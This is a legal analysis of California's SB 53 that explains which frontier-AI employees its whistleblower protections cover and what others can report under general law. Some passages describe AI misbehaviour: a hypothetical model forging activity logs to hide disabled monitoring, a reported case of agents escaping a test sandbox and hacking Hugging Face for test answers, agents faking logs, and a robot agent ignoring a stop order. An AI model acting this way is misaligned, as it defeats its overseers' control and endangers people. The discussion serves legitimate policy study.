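# Which Workers California's SB 53 Protects When They Report Frontier AI Risks

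## What SB 53 requires and how it protects people who report

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires the companies that train the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report certain serious incidents to the state. It also forbids them from punishing certain employees who report danger. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its broader predecessor, SB 1047, in September 2024. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and the law firm ZwillGen gives its effective date as January 1, 2026.

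The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called the bill a "very light-touch approach". SB 53 sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. Each large company must write, publish and follow its own safety rules. Outsiders can read the rules but can rarely see whether the company follows them, so detecting violations depends heavily on what employees feel free to report. In the act's opening findings, the Legislature named whistleblower protections among the "key instruments to increase transparency".

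### What developers must do

Two definitions in SB 53 determine which duties a company has. A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion). A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The full text is in *California SB 53* (2025) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

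| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Report of critical safety incidents to the state Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery | The same |
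| No materially false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | The same, plus statements about following its own framework |
| Published safety framework | Not required | Required, with a review at least once a year |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Not required | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

The safety framework, which SB 53 calls a "frontier AI framework", must describe how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does when one is, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it responds to incidents. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a frontier developer of any size must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within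 24 hours. The ban on false statements exempts statements a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

Only the attorney general can sue over these duties. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking that penalty. Its employees can still report the concealment as a violation of the law, which matters for the whistleblower rules below.

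### Which companies meet the definitions

SB 53 creates no register of frontier developers and does not require them to publish the computing power used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate which companies qualify. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers as of January 26, 2026, and classifies only OpenAI as large.

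That list is nearly a year old and almost certainly too short. Anthropic, Google and Meta are the obvious additions. The Assembly committee described Anthropic as "a frontier model developer" in September 2025. All three meet the revenue threshold, since Anthropic's sales run to billions of dollars and the affiliate rule counts all of Google's and Meta's revenue. The same rule probably makes xAI a large frontier developer now that it belongs to SpaceX. It is uncertain whether these companies' models meet the computing power threshold, though it would be surprising if their 2026 models fell below it.

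The set of companies that SB 53 covers may also change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California faces as it implements the law. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The law does not include its definition of protected employees in these annual recommendations.

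### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
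- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

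The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. LawAI pointed out that it excludes a risk of 49 deaths and may exclude a model that threatens hundreds of people through separate events at different times. It also excludes a cyberattack of any size that a human directs the model to commit. An employee worried about a model that makes ordinary criminals much more productive may have a serious concern that doesn't count as a catastrophic risk.

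A *critical safety incident* is mostly something that has already happened. SB 53 lists four kinds. The examples here are invented.

- **Theft or tampering that leads to harm.** Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine its output), alters them or copies them out, and death or injury results. Example: hackers steal a model and use it to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.
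- **A catastrophic risk that comes true.** Example: a model coaches a group through making a nerve agent, and its release kills 60 people.
- **Loss of control that kills or injures.** Example: an AI agent running warehouse machinery ignores an order to stop, and a machine crushes a worker's hand.
- **Deception of the developer.** A model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Example: during routine internal work, a model capable of serious cyberattacks forges its activity logs so that staff will not notice it has switched off their monitoring.

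SB 53 defines these terms differently in two places. The definitions in the Business and Professions Code determine what developers must report. Those in section 1107 of the Labor Code, which the legal publisher FindLaw reproduces, apply to whistleblowers and are broader in two ways. They cover any foundation model of a frontier developer, including models below the computing threshold, and they include theft of weights that leads only to loss of property. For example, if thieves used a stolen model to empty a few bank accounts and hurt nobody, the developer would not have to report the theft, but it would still count as a critical safety incident when deciding which employees SB 53 protects.

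The reporting duty was first seriously tested in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that agents running on two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) found that three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm of a kind that had not occurred, which left only deception. They thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the test was not designed to provoke this behaviour, but they doubted that the break-in demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

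State officials agreed that OpenAI had no duty to report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that an official of the Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation that found agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That strengthens the evidence of deception but does little to settle whether there was a catastrophic risk. An employee who had told the attorney general that OpenAI was illegally failing to report an incident would have been alleging a breach that the state's own officials do not think took place.

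### Danger reports and violation reports

California employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason, but a whistleblower law bars them from firing, demoting, suing or otherwise punishing a worker for making a protected report. It does not require anyone to report. It protects only certain people, on certain subjects, when they report to certain recipients, so a worker who does not meet all three conditions may have no claim.

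SB 53's own protection, in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, applies to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or the public. A frontier developer may not retaliate against the employee for reporting, or use a policy or contract, such as a confidentiality agreement, to prevent the report.

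The section covers reports on two subjects, and most of the difficulty in SB 53 comes from the difference between them.

A **danger report** is a report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It doesn't require that anyone broke a law. For example, a biologist on a company's risk team might become convinced that a model about to be released would give real help to someone making a pathogen. Even if the company has fully followed its published framework and described its tests honestly, so that there is no violation to report, the biologist can still report the danger.

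A **violation report** is a report that the employer has broken a law, including SB 53 itself. If the same company falsely announced that it had tested the model for biological risks, that would be a false statement about catastrophic risk, and telling the attorney general would be a violation report. The two kinds of report can overlap, as when a company lies about a test that revealed a real danger.

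The difference matters because Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, already protected employees in every industry who report violations. SB 53 leaves that law in place for staff who are not covered employees. SB 53 adds protection for reports of danger, but only for covered employees.

SB 53 does help other employees indirectly, by creating new legal requirements that a company can violate. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own published safety policy often broke no law. A large frontier developer now violates the law if it ignores its policy, makes a misleading claim about it, fails to publish a required transparency report or fails to report a critical safety incident. LawAI regards this as the law's major success.

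Employees' reports of danger fill a gap in developers' own reporting duties. As LawAI observed, SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a substantial danger that has not yet caused harm. Large developers send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, but they assess those risks themselves. If managers play down a danger, the state may hear of it only from an employee.

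In both kinds of report, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" the claim, so an employee who had reasonable grounds but turns out to be wrong is still protected. That would help the hypothetical OpenAI employee, since lawyers who study the statute found the reporting question open. It helps less with danger reports, where the employee must have grounds to think that a risk could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI worried that a threshold so hard to calculate would discourage people from reporting.

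Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person who reported every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, which is a lower standard than reasonable cause. An employee with an honest but weakly supported concern can therefore use it properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and retaliates against them.

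If a covered employee shows in court that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. The Labor Commissioner can also fine an employer, but only up to $10,000 for a violation, which LawAI thought too little to deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

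### The law's status in December 2026

The Legislature appears to have left SB 53's text unchanged in its 2026 session. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) highlighted two new laws on AI audits: SB 813, which sets up a system of independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Neither deals with whistleblowers. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said of SB 53 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

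More legislation is likely. OpenAI now favours a stronger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On November 18, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposed mandatory safety standards, independent testing, wider incident reporting and a state power to shut down dangerous models. The main proposals do not change SB 53's whistleblower sections. By late November, Newsom had not decided whether to call lawmakers back before his term ends, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

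SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. As of September, the United States had no comprehensive AI statute that might displace it. Moses (2026) wrote in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a LessWrong post, that a Justice Department task force on AI litigation is targeting California's laws. That is weak evidence of a threat to SB 53 in particular, and no federal suit against it seems to have followed. No court appears to have interpreted the whistleblower sections either. LawAI expected in January that judges might have to decide who counts as a covered employee, and that question is still open.

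## Who counts as a covered employee

Section 1107 of the Labor Code defines a covered employee in one sentence, as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Legislature provided no job titles or examples, and no procedure for workers to find out in advance whether they qualify. Until a court interprets the definition, the best evidence of its meaning is its wording and the rest of the enacted bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

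Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that their information shows a danger or a violation, but it makes no similar allowance for a reasonable mistake about whether they are covered. An engineer who reasonably but wrongly thinks she is a covered employee therefore has no claim under that section, even if the warning of danger she sends the attorney general is well-founded.

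### The definition phrase by phrase

Section 1107 does not define *employee*, but the term appears to exclude contractors, since a California State Assembly committee analysis listed their removal among the bill's amendments. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press, reported that the final wording excludes "thousands of low- and mid-level staff". Those staff are excluded because of their duties, not their rank, so a junior analyst who tests models for dangerous capabilities has a much better claim to protection than a vice-president of sales.

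*Responsible for* could mean that a task is part of someone's job, or that the person answers for the result. Under the second meaning, only team heads might qualify. The first fits better, because ordinary staff do the work of "assessing". The definition does not contain "primarily" or "solely", so a duty that takes up one afternoon a week should be enough. It also does not require the employer to have designated anyone. A court would probably look at the work a person actually did, since a developer could otherwise shrink the protected group by rewriting job descriptions. Still, the phrase requires more than access or influence, so an engineer does not become responsible for a risk just by seeing a colleague's alarming test results.

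Any one of *assessing, managing, or addressing* is enough. A researcher who measures whether a model could help someone make a pathogen is assessing risk, and an executive who sets the test score above which the company delays a release is managing it. "Addressing" is the broadest verb and plausibly covers anyone whose job is to make an incident less likely or less harmful, such as an engineer who builds the filter that blocks questions about nerve agents. The Legislature used similar words to define a company's published safety framework, as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the people who carry out that framework are the most obvious candidates for coverage.

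Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's note to employers, describes the protected group as employees involved in "risk assessment, safety management, or incident response". That describes the core of the group fairly, but "involved in" is looser than the statute's "responsible for", and incident response is only part of addressing risk, since most of that work happens before any incident.

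The words *risk of* mean that an employee can be covered even if no incident has happened. A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the definition of a covered employee does not limit the risk in that way, so someone whose job is to guard against a remote possibility can still qualify.

*Critical safety incidents* are the four kinds of event described earlier, and different staff address each one. Security teams address the risk that theft of a model's weights leads to harm. People who test for weapons knowledge or cyberattack skills, and those who build safeguards against misuse, address the risk of a catastrophe. Researchers who study whether models follow instructions, and engineers who monitor models used inside the company, address loss of control and deception. People who work on a frontier developer's smaller models can also qualify, since the Labor Code definition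 includes them.

### The incidents describe the job, not the report

Some accounts of SB 53 treat the four incidents as the only things a worker may report. The Public Press wrote that the amendments protect whistleblowers for only four types of incident, three of which require that injury or death has already occurred. Luskin (2025) similarly objected in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that concerns "should not need to result in these dramatic occurrences to be worthy of whistleblowing".

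SB 53 does not limit protection to reports made after a "critical safety incident." Section 1107.1, which sets out the protected subjects, does not contain that phrase, and the whistleblower chapter uses it only once, to define a covered employee. The biologist in the earlier example, who fears that a model will help someone make a pathogen, therefore does not have to wait until someone gets hurt. When the Public Press asked Senator Wiener whether the law protects employees who raise concerns before harm occurs, he correctly replied, "I think it would be before or after."

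LawAI pointed out that SB 53 does not protect a warning just because it concerns the risk of a critical safety incident. Suppose an engineer in charge of safety for warehouse robots that run on a foundation model thinks they will ignore a stop command and crush someone. She is a covered employee because preventing that incident is her job. But crushing one worker does not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, so if the company has not violated the law, her warning is neither a danger report nor a violation report. Section 1107.1 does not protect it, though other laws, such as those on workplace safety, might.

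The definition can also miss people who are well placed to spot violations. LawAI noted that SB 53 creates work for several kinds of staff, but its own whistleblower protection covers only employees whose work includes responsibility for critical safety incidents. An employee who compiles the transparency report for a new model may be the first to notice a false passage. If she has no other connection to the model's risks, she probably has to rely on Section 1102.5, the general whistleblower law.

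### The narrow reading and the broad one

LawAI describes a narrow and a broad reading of "covered employee." The narrow reading covers only members of a company's safety team, or only those members who work on catastrophic risk. The broad reading covers anyone with some responsibility for such risk, including anyone with information security duties, and could apply to a substantial percentage of all staff.

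Commentators disagree about how broad the definition is. Luskin called it "quite narrow", and the Public Press described protection for employees "in critical safety roles". Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, wrote of an "ambiguously defined subset" of employees. LawAI thought that most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are probably covered.

Three features of the bill favour the narrow reading:

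- Section 1107.1 preserves the rights of "employees who are not covered employees". The Legislature evidently expected a good number of people to fall outside the definition, and an interpretation that took in nearly everyone would leave that clause with little to do.
- "Responsible for" suggests an assigned duty. The Legislature could have written "whose work relates to".
- The chapter's title is "Whistleblower Protections: Catastrophic Risks in AI Foundation Models". This is weaker evidence, since the title describes the subject of danger reports equally well.

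The first argument for the broad reading is that the Legislature defined "covered employee" using the term "critical safety incidents", not "catastrophic risk". It had defined "catastrophic risk" immediately before, and could have used that term if it meant to protect only the staff who work on catastrophic risk. Two of the four kinds of critical safety incident can fall far short of a catastrophe, since a loss of control counts if it injures one person and a theft of weights counts if it causes any loss of property.

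The duties that SB 53 places on large developers also support a broad reading of "covered employee." Their frameworks must address theft of model weights, incident response, and decisions to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, so managing catastrophic risk is work for several departments. It would be odd for the law to require a company to plan for the theft of its weights but treat the people who prevent that theft as having no role in managing the risk.

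Section 5 of the bill provides that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which include greater transparency through whistleblowing. This helps a judge choose between two plausible meanings, but it does not allow the judge to ignore the words "responsible for".

The text fits the broad reading better, provided that reading has a limit. Nearly everyone at an AI company has to lock their laptop and report suspicious emails, which in a loose sense reduces the risk that someone steals a model. If such duties were enough, the definition would exclude almost nobody. A sensible limit would be to require a duty aimed at one of the four risks, beyond the rules that apply to all staff. Luskin's paraphrase, which excludes employees whose work does not "directly address" the risk, comes close to this, although "directly" is her word and not the Legislature's. The main uncertainty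 is how directly a court would require the duty to address the risk.

### Security staff and the theft of model weights

Security staff are the largest group whose status depends on which reading is chosen. The Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident helps them qualify because it includes a theft of weights that causes only loss of property, while the definition used for incident reporting does not. The enacted bill contains both definitions. The Assembly committee's analysis mentions an amendment that limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, but it does not explain why the two codes differ.

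The Labor Code sets no minimum size for the property loss, so a security engineer qualifies if her job is to prevent a theft that could lead to fraud, which is among the most predictable uses of a stolen model. She doesn't have to argue that a thief might use the model to kill someone. She might have qualified under the other definition too, because she is responsible for a *risk*, and any theft of a powerful model carries some risk of injury. But the property clause removes the argument that deaths from stolen weights are too speculative to be part of her job.

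It is also unclear whether the theft is itself a loss of property. For the reporting rules, the Legislature defined property as "tangible or intangible", which would naturally include weights, but that definition applies only to the Business and Professions Code chapter. The Labor Code chapter borrows three other definitions from that chapter but not this one. The company also still has its weights after they are copied, and the words "results in" suggest some consequence beyond the copying.

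The property clause determines only who is protected, not what they may report. If a theft only cost a few people money, a company that keeps quiet about it commits no violation for covered employees to report. A danger report still has to concern a catastrophic risk. Security staff will sometimes have grounds to make one, because the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's "storage" of a model. An engineer who believes that the company guards a model too loosely, and that the model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon, can report the danger before anyone steals the model.

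### Five jobs under both readings

The table shows whether five hypothetical employees of a frontier developer would likely be covered. Real jobs often mix several of these duties.

| Employee | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations researcher who tests for dangerous capabilities | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Security engineer who protects model weights | Doubtful | Qualifies |
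| Pretraining engineer | Does not qualify | Qualifies only with a specific safety duty |
| Product manager | Does not qualify | Qualifies if the job includes decisions on safeguards or risk |
| In-house lawyer | Does not qualify | Arguable if the job includes judging incidents or risks |

An **evaluations researcher** who tests whether a model can help build a weapon or escape monitoring is the easiest case, because that work is plainly risk assessment. The job title alone isn't enough, though. A researcher with the same title who measures how well the model translates Portuguese has no evident claim to coverage. One who measures general coding ability falls in between, and has a good argument if the company uses the scores to decide whether a model could carry out serious cyberattacks.

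Under the narrow reading, a **security engineer** is not covered if only the safety team qualifies. If the test is instead whether an employee is assigned to work on catastrophic risk, she has a fair argument that she is covered, because her company's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights. A security engineer who looks after the payroll system has a weaker claim on either reading, unless someone could reach the weights through that system.

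A **pretraining engineer** runs the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of text and other data. This work creates the capabilities that make a model dangerous, and the engineer may understand them better than anyone on the safety team. But that alone does not make the engineer a covered employee, because the definition requires responsibility for assessing, managing or addressing the risk. The engineer would be covered if their tasks included removing virology papers from the training data or watching the run for signs that the model is getting around its controls.

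Most of a **product manager's** work, such as choosing features and setting launch dates, has no connection with the four incidents. But large developers must describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to deploy a model. A product manager who takes part in that review, and can delay a launch because a safeguard is too weak, is managing risk, while one who is only told the outcome is not.

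The **in-house lawyer** is the hardest case. A lawyer who decides whether the company must report an event to the Office of Emergency Services is classifying something that has already happened, which is not obviously the same as assessing the *risk* of an incident. For deception by a model, however, the classification depends on whether the event shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, so he must assess risk. His claim is weaker if he only advises the people who decide. A lawyer also owes the company a professional duty of confidentiality, and SB 53 contains no rule on how that duty fits with the right to report.

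### What depends on the status

The main benefit is protection for danger reports, which the general law does not give.

Covered employee status also affects which colleagues can receive a protected report. A manager with authority over the reporter does not have to be a covered employee, but any other colleague must be one and must also have authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. So if an evaluations researcher tells a friend on the pretraining team about a danger, section 1107.1 probably doesn't protect the conversation. Section 1102.5 is broader for reports of violations, since it covers those made to any employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

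This rule also supports the broad reading. Companies usually send internal complaints to compliance staff, who are rarely on the safety team. Under the narrow reading, a researcher who reported a danger directly to a compliance officer might have told someone outside the list of protected recipients. The broad reading avoids this problem because an officer whose job is to follow up reports of catastrophic danger is addressing the risk, and so counts as a covered employee.

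Frontier developers must also give covered employees "clear notice" of their rights. Greenberg Traurig told employers that the notice must go to all employees, but the statute requires it only for covered ones. A company can comply by permanently displaying the notice in its workplaces and giving equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or by sending each covered employee a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it. A company that displays the notice need not decide which of its office staff are covered, but one that sends written notices needs a list of recipients. Receiving a written notice is useful evidence that the company considered someone a covered employee, though a company cannot take away a person's status by leaving them off the list.

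Large frontier developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, and may open it to other staff. LawAI warned that restricting access makes the channel's users easier to identify, because fewer people could have written any given report. SB 53 does not explicitly prohibit companies from trying to identify them.

Covered-employee status will also affect official statistics. Starting January 1, 2027, the attorney general must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about covered employees' reports, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The attorney general doesn't have to include violation reports that other employees make under Section 1102.5, so the totals may understate how often AI workers contact the state. To compile the totals, the attorney general's office will have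 to decide who counts as a covered employee, though the law doesn't require it to publish its interpretation.

SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone can request state documents. Other employees' reports do not get this exemption, though another might apply.

### How developers have applied the definition

No frontier developer appears to have published which employees it treats as covered. The closest is OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, which never uses the term "covered employee". It applies to all "OpenAI Personnel", including employees, interns, agents and the company's extended workforce. It lets all of them use an anonymous reporting line and forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. It also states that they may use the California attorney general's hotline to report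 violations of SB 53 or "potentially catastrophic safety issues".

*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, took this to suggest that OpenAI regards all of its employees as covered. AIWI praised the approach but added that OpenAI should be clearer if this interpretation was wrong. The inference is weak because the policy is also open to contractors, whom SB 53 does not name as covered, so OpenAI may have found it easier to run one channel for everybody. A company that lets all staff use its hotline can still argue in court that a particular engineer was not a covered employee.

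The policy adds a promise from the company, but AIWI cautioned that internal policies do not create enforceable rights unless they explicitly do so. AIWI also found no commitment in the policy to the yearly notice of rights. OpenAI may send one anyway, but the public document does not indicate who would receive it.

Other companies have published less. AIWI reported that Anthropic's public policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, and leaves other misconduct to policies that were not yet public. The public policy is for employees and board members generally, not only staff with particular safety duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, though Google's code of conduct promises no retaliation against employees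 or extended workforce. AIWI found in January 2026 that xAI and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies either.

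## What engineers outside safety roles can still report

An engineer who trains models, runs data centres or writes product code usually has no duty aimed at critical safety incidents, so she is probably not a covered employee. If her employer punishes her for speaking up, her main protection is Section 1102.5, which applies whatever her job is, but only if she reports a violation of law.

### How Section 1102.5 works

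*Section 1102.5* of the California Labor Code (2024) protects employees regardless of their job duties, so a pretraining engineer, a recruiter and a safety researcher have the same rights under it. It applies to both private and public employers, according to *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law* (Smith, 2026), a guide by an employment lawyer. Independent contractors are generally not covered unless they meet the legal test of an employee.

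As under section 1107.1, the employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief, but here the belief must be that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. According to Smith, her motive is irrelevant, so an engineer who reports a manager partly out of spite is still protected. A general complaint that the company is reckless does not qualify, because it doesn't point to anything illegal.

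Section 1102.5 covers reports to four kinds of recipient:

- a government or law enforcement agency;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation;
- a public body that is conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

Section 1102.5 covers reports of violations to more recipients than section 1107.1, where the attorney general is the only state official. As LawAI noted, an employee can use section 1102.5 to report a violation to the Office of Emergency Services. She could also go to the police or testify at a legislative hearing. Neither section covers a report to a journalist, or a warning to another company that a model has attacked it.

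Internal reports count as protected even when reporting is part of the employee's job or the recipient already knew the information. Smith cites the California Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* for the second point, which matters at an AI company because the managers who receive a complaint about a failed test may have already seen the results.

Section 1102.5 also bars an employer from punishing an employee because it thinks she might report a violation, or because she refuses to take part in one. For example, an engineer can refuse a manager's order to delete a bad result from a legally required report. Section 1107.1 has no rule on refusal, so the employees it covers also rely on section 1102.5 for this protection.

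LawAI criticized SB 53 for leaving out family members, since Bay Area couples often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 bars employers from punishing an employee because a relative reported a violation, but that ban doesn't cover punishment for a relative's report of a danger.

The main weakness of the general law for AI staff is its trade secret exception. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. A developer could argue that its training methods, test results or security arrangements are trade secrets, and that it dismissed the engineer for disclosing them. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, so a covered employee who reports a violation of SB 53 is safer than a colleague who is not covered and sends the attorney general the same documents. An engineer can reduce the risk by describing what happened without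 handing over code or technical details.

The burden of proof in court is the same as under section 1107.1. Smith writes that since 2024 the law has also presumed retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report. The presumption is not in the text of section 1102.5, and he traces it to an act that amended several Labor Code sections. Employees have three years to sue or one year to complain to the Labor Commissioner, and they don't have to go to the commissioner before suing. They can win reinstatement, lost pay and damages for distress, and any civil penalty also goes to them.

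### The clause that keeps the general law in place

Section 1107.1(j)(1) provides that the new protection "does not impair or limit the applicability of Section 1102.5" (text from FindLaw). The subsection mentions the right of employees who are not covered employees to report violations of SB 53.

The clause makes it very hard for a developer to argue that only covered employees may report violations of SB 53, though it creates no new right. Without it, a developer could have argued that the Legislature meant to deny that right to everyone else, because section 1107.1 expressly gives it to covered employees and courts often let a specific statute override a general one on the same subject.

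The general law also covers reports of violations of the whistleblower chapter itself. An engineer outside the safety team can report that the company fired a covered colleague for reporting a danger, or made safety staff sign a contract that forbids them to contact the attorney general. She can also report a large developer for having no anonymous internal reporting channel. Covered employees would also have to use the general law to report these violations, because section 1107.1 does not list them among the subjects those employees may report.

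### Violations of SB 53 that any employee can report

An employee could report a violation of any duty in SB 53. The table lists what the employee would need reasonable grounds to believe in each case.

| Violation | Which developers | What the employee needs grounds to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading safety statement | All frontier developers | The company made a materially false or misleading claim about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk |
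| Misleading statement about the framework | Large only | The company made a materially false or misleading claim that it follows its own framework |
| Breach of the framework | Large only | The company did not do what its published framework commits it to do |
| Missed incident report | All frontier developers | A critical safety incident happened and the company did not report it in time |
| Missing transparency report | All frontier developers | The company released a new or substantially modified frontier model without the report, or left out a required part |
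| Unexplained change to the framework | Large only | The company made a material change and did not publish it with a justification within 30 days |
| Missing summary of internal risks | Large only | The company did not send the Office of Emergency Services its assessments of risk from internal use on schedule |

Misleading statements are harder to report because SB 53 exempts those that a company made reasonably and in good faith. An engineer may know that a claim is false without knowing what its writer knew. She can still reasonably believe that the company broke the law, since she has to judge from the facts she has. If she has already told the company that the claim is false, the company will struggle to plead good faith when it repeats the claim.

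An engineer may not know whether the company missed an incident report, because the state keeps these reports out of public records. LawAI observed that this gives a company a reason to tell its staff when it has filed one.

SB 53 also lets any member of the public report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the law may not protect an engineer who does so. If the company has already reported the incident properly, her report discloses no violation, and Section 1102.5 does not cover it. The office must review developers' reports but need not review the public's.

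A gap in a published document is not necessarily a violation. SB 53 lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redaction where they can. An engineer who has seen the full version can sometimes tell when a redaction only hides an embarrassing result.

### Why specific promises give employees more to report

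A large developer must follow the framework it writes for itself, so how much an ordinary engineer can report depends partly on how precise that framework is.

A precise promise in a company's framework gives an engineer a much stronger claim to protection than a vague one, even when the danger is the same. Suppose a framework promises "appropriate monitoring" of tests in which a model attempts cyberattacks. An engineer who finds such a test running unwatched overnight can argue that this was not appropriate, but the company can answer that its automatic alarms were enough. If the framework instead promises that two engineers will watch every such test and stop it when the model reaches the internet, the unwatched test is a clear breach.

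The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders could check that promise because it concerned publication. Most promises about testing, security or monitoring concern what happens inside the company, where only staff can see a breach.

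A framework could also give the engineer herself some protection. If it promises that the company will not punish anyone who raises a safety concern, a large developer that fires her for raising one has broken its framework, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. That would not give her a claim of her own under section 1107.1, but the risk of a penalty would give the company a reason not to retaliate.

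This route has limits. A framework deals with catastrophic risk, so a promise in it about a lesser harm may not be enforceable, and a promise in a blog post is not part of the framework. A company can withdraw a commitment if it publishes the change and a justification. It also has an incentive to be vague, because precise promises expose it to penalties and staff reports. Smaller frontier developers are not required to have a framework, so one that ignores its own safety policy violates SB 53 only if it also misleads the public or breaks another of its duties under the law.

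### Dangers that break no law or promise

The general law does not protect an engineer who reports a serious danger but sees no violation. The biologist in the earlier example, who feared that a new model would help someone make a pathogen, could make a protected report even though the company had followed its framework. If a pretraining engineer sends the attorney general the same evidence, the company can fire her without violating either section.

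An engineer outside a safety role could take her evidence to a covered colleague, who could then report the danger with protection. But her conversation with that colleague would not be protected, and the company might well work out that the information came from her.

Other California protections fill only small parts of this gap. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups pointed to section 6310 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who report unsafe working conditions or practices. That section would help the engineer in the earlier example who fears that a warehouse robot will crush someone, at least if her co-workers are at risk. It is poorly suited to reports of dangers to the public, such as a model that could help release a pathogen or attack a power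 grid.

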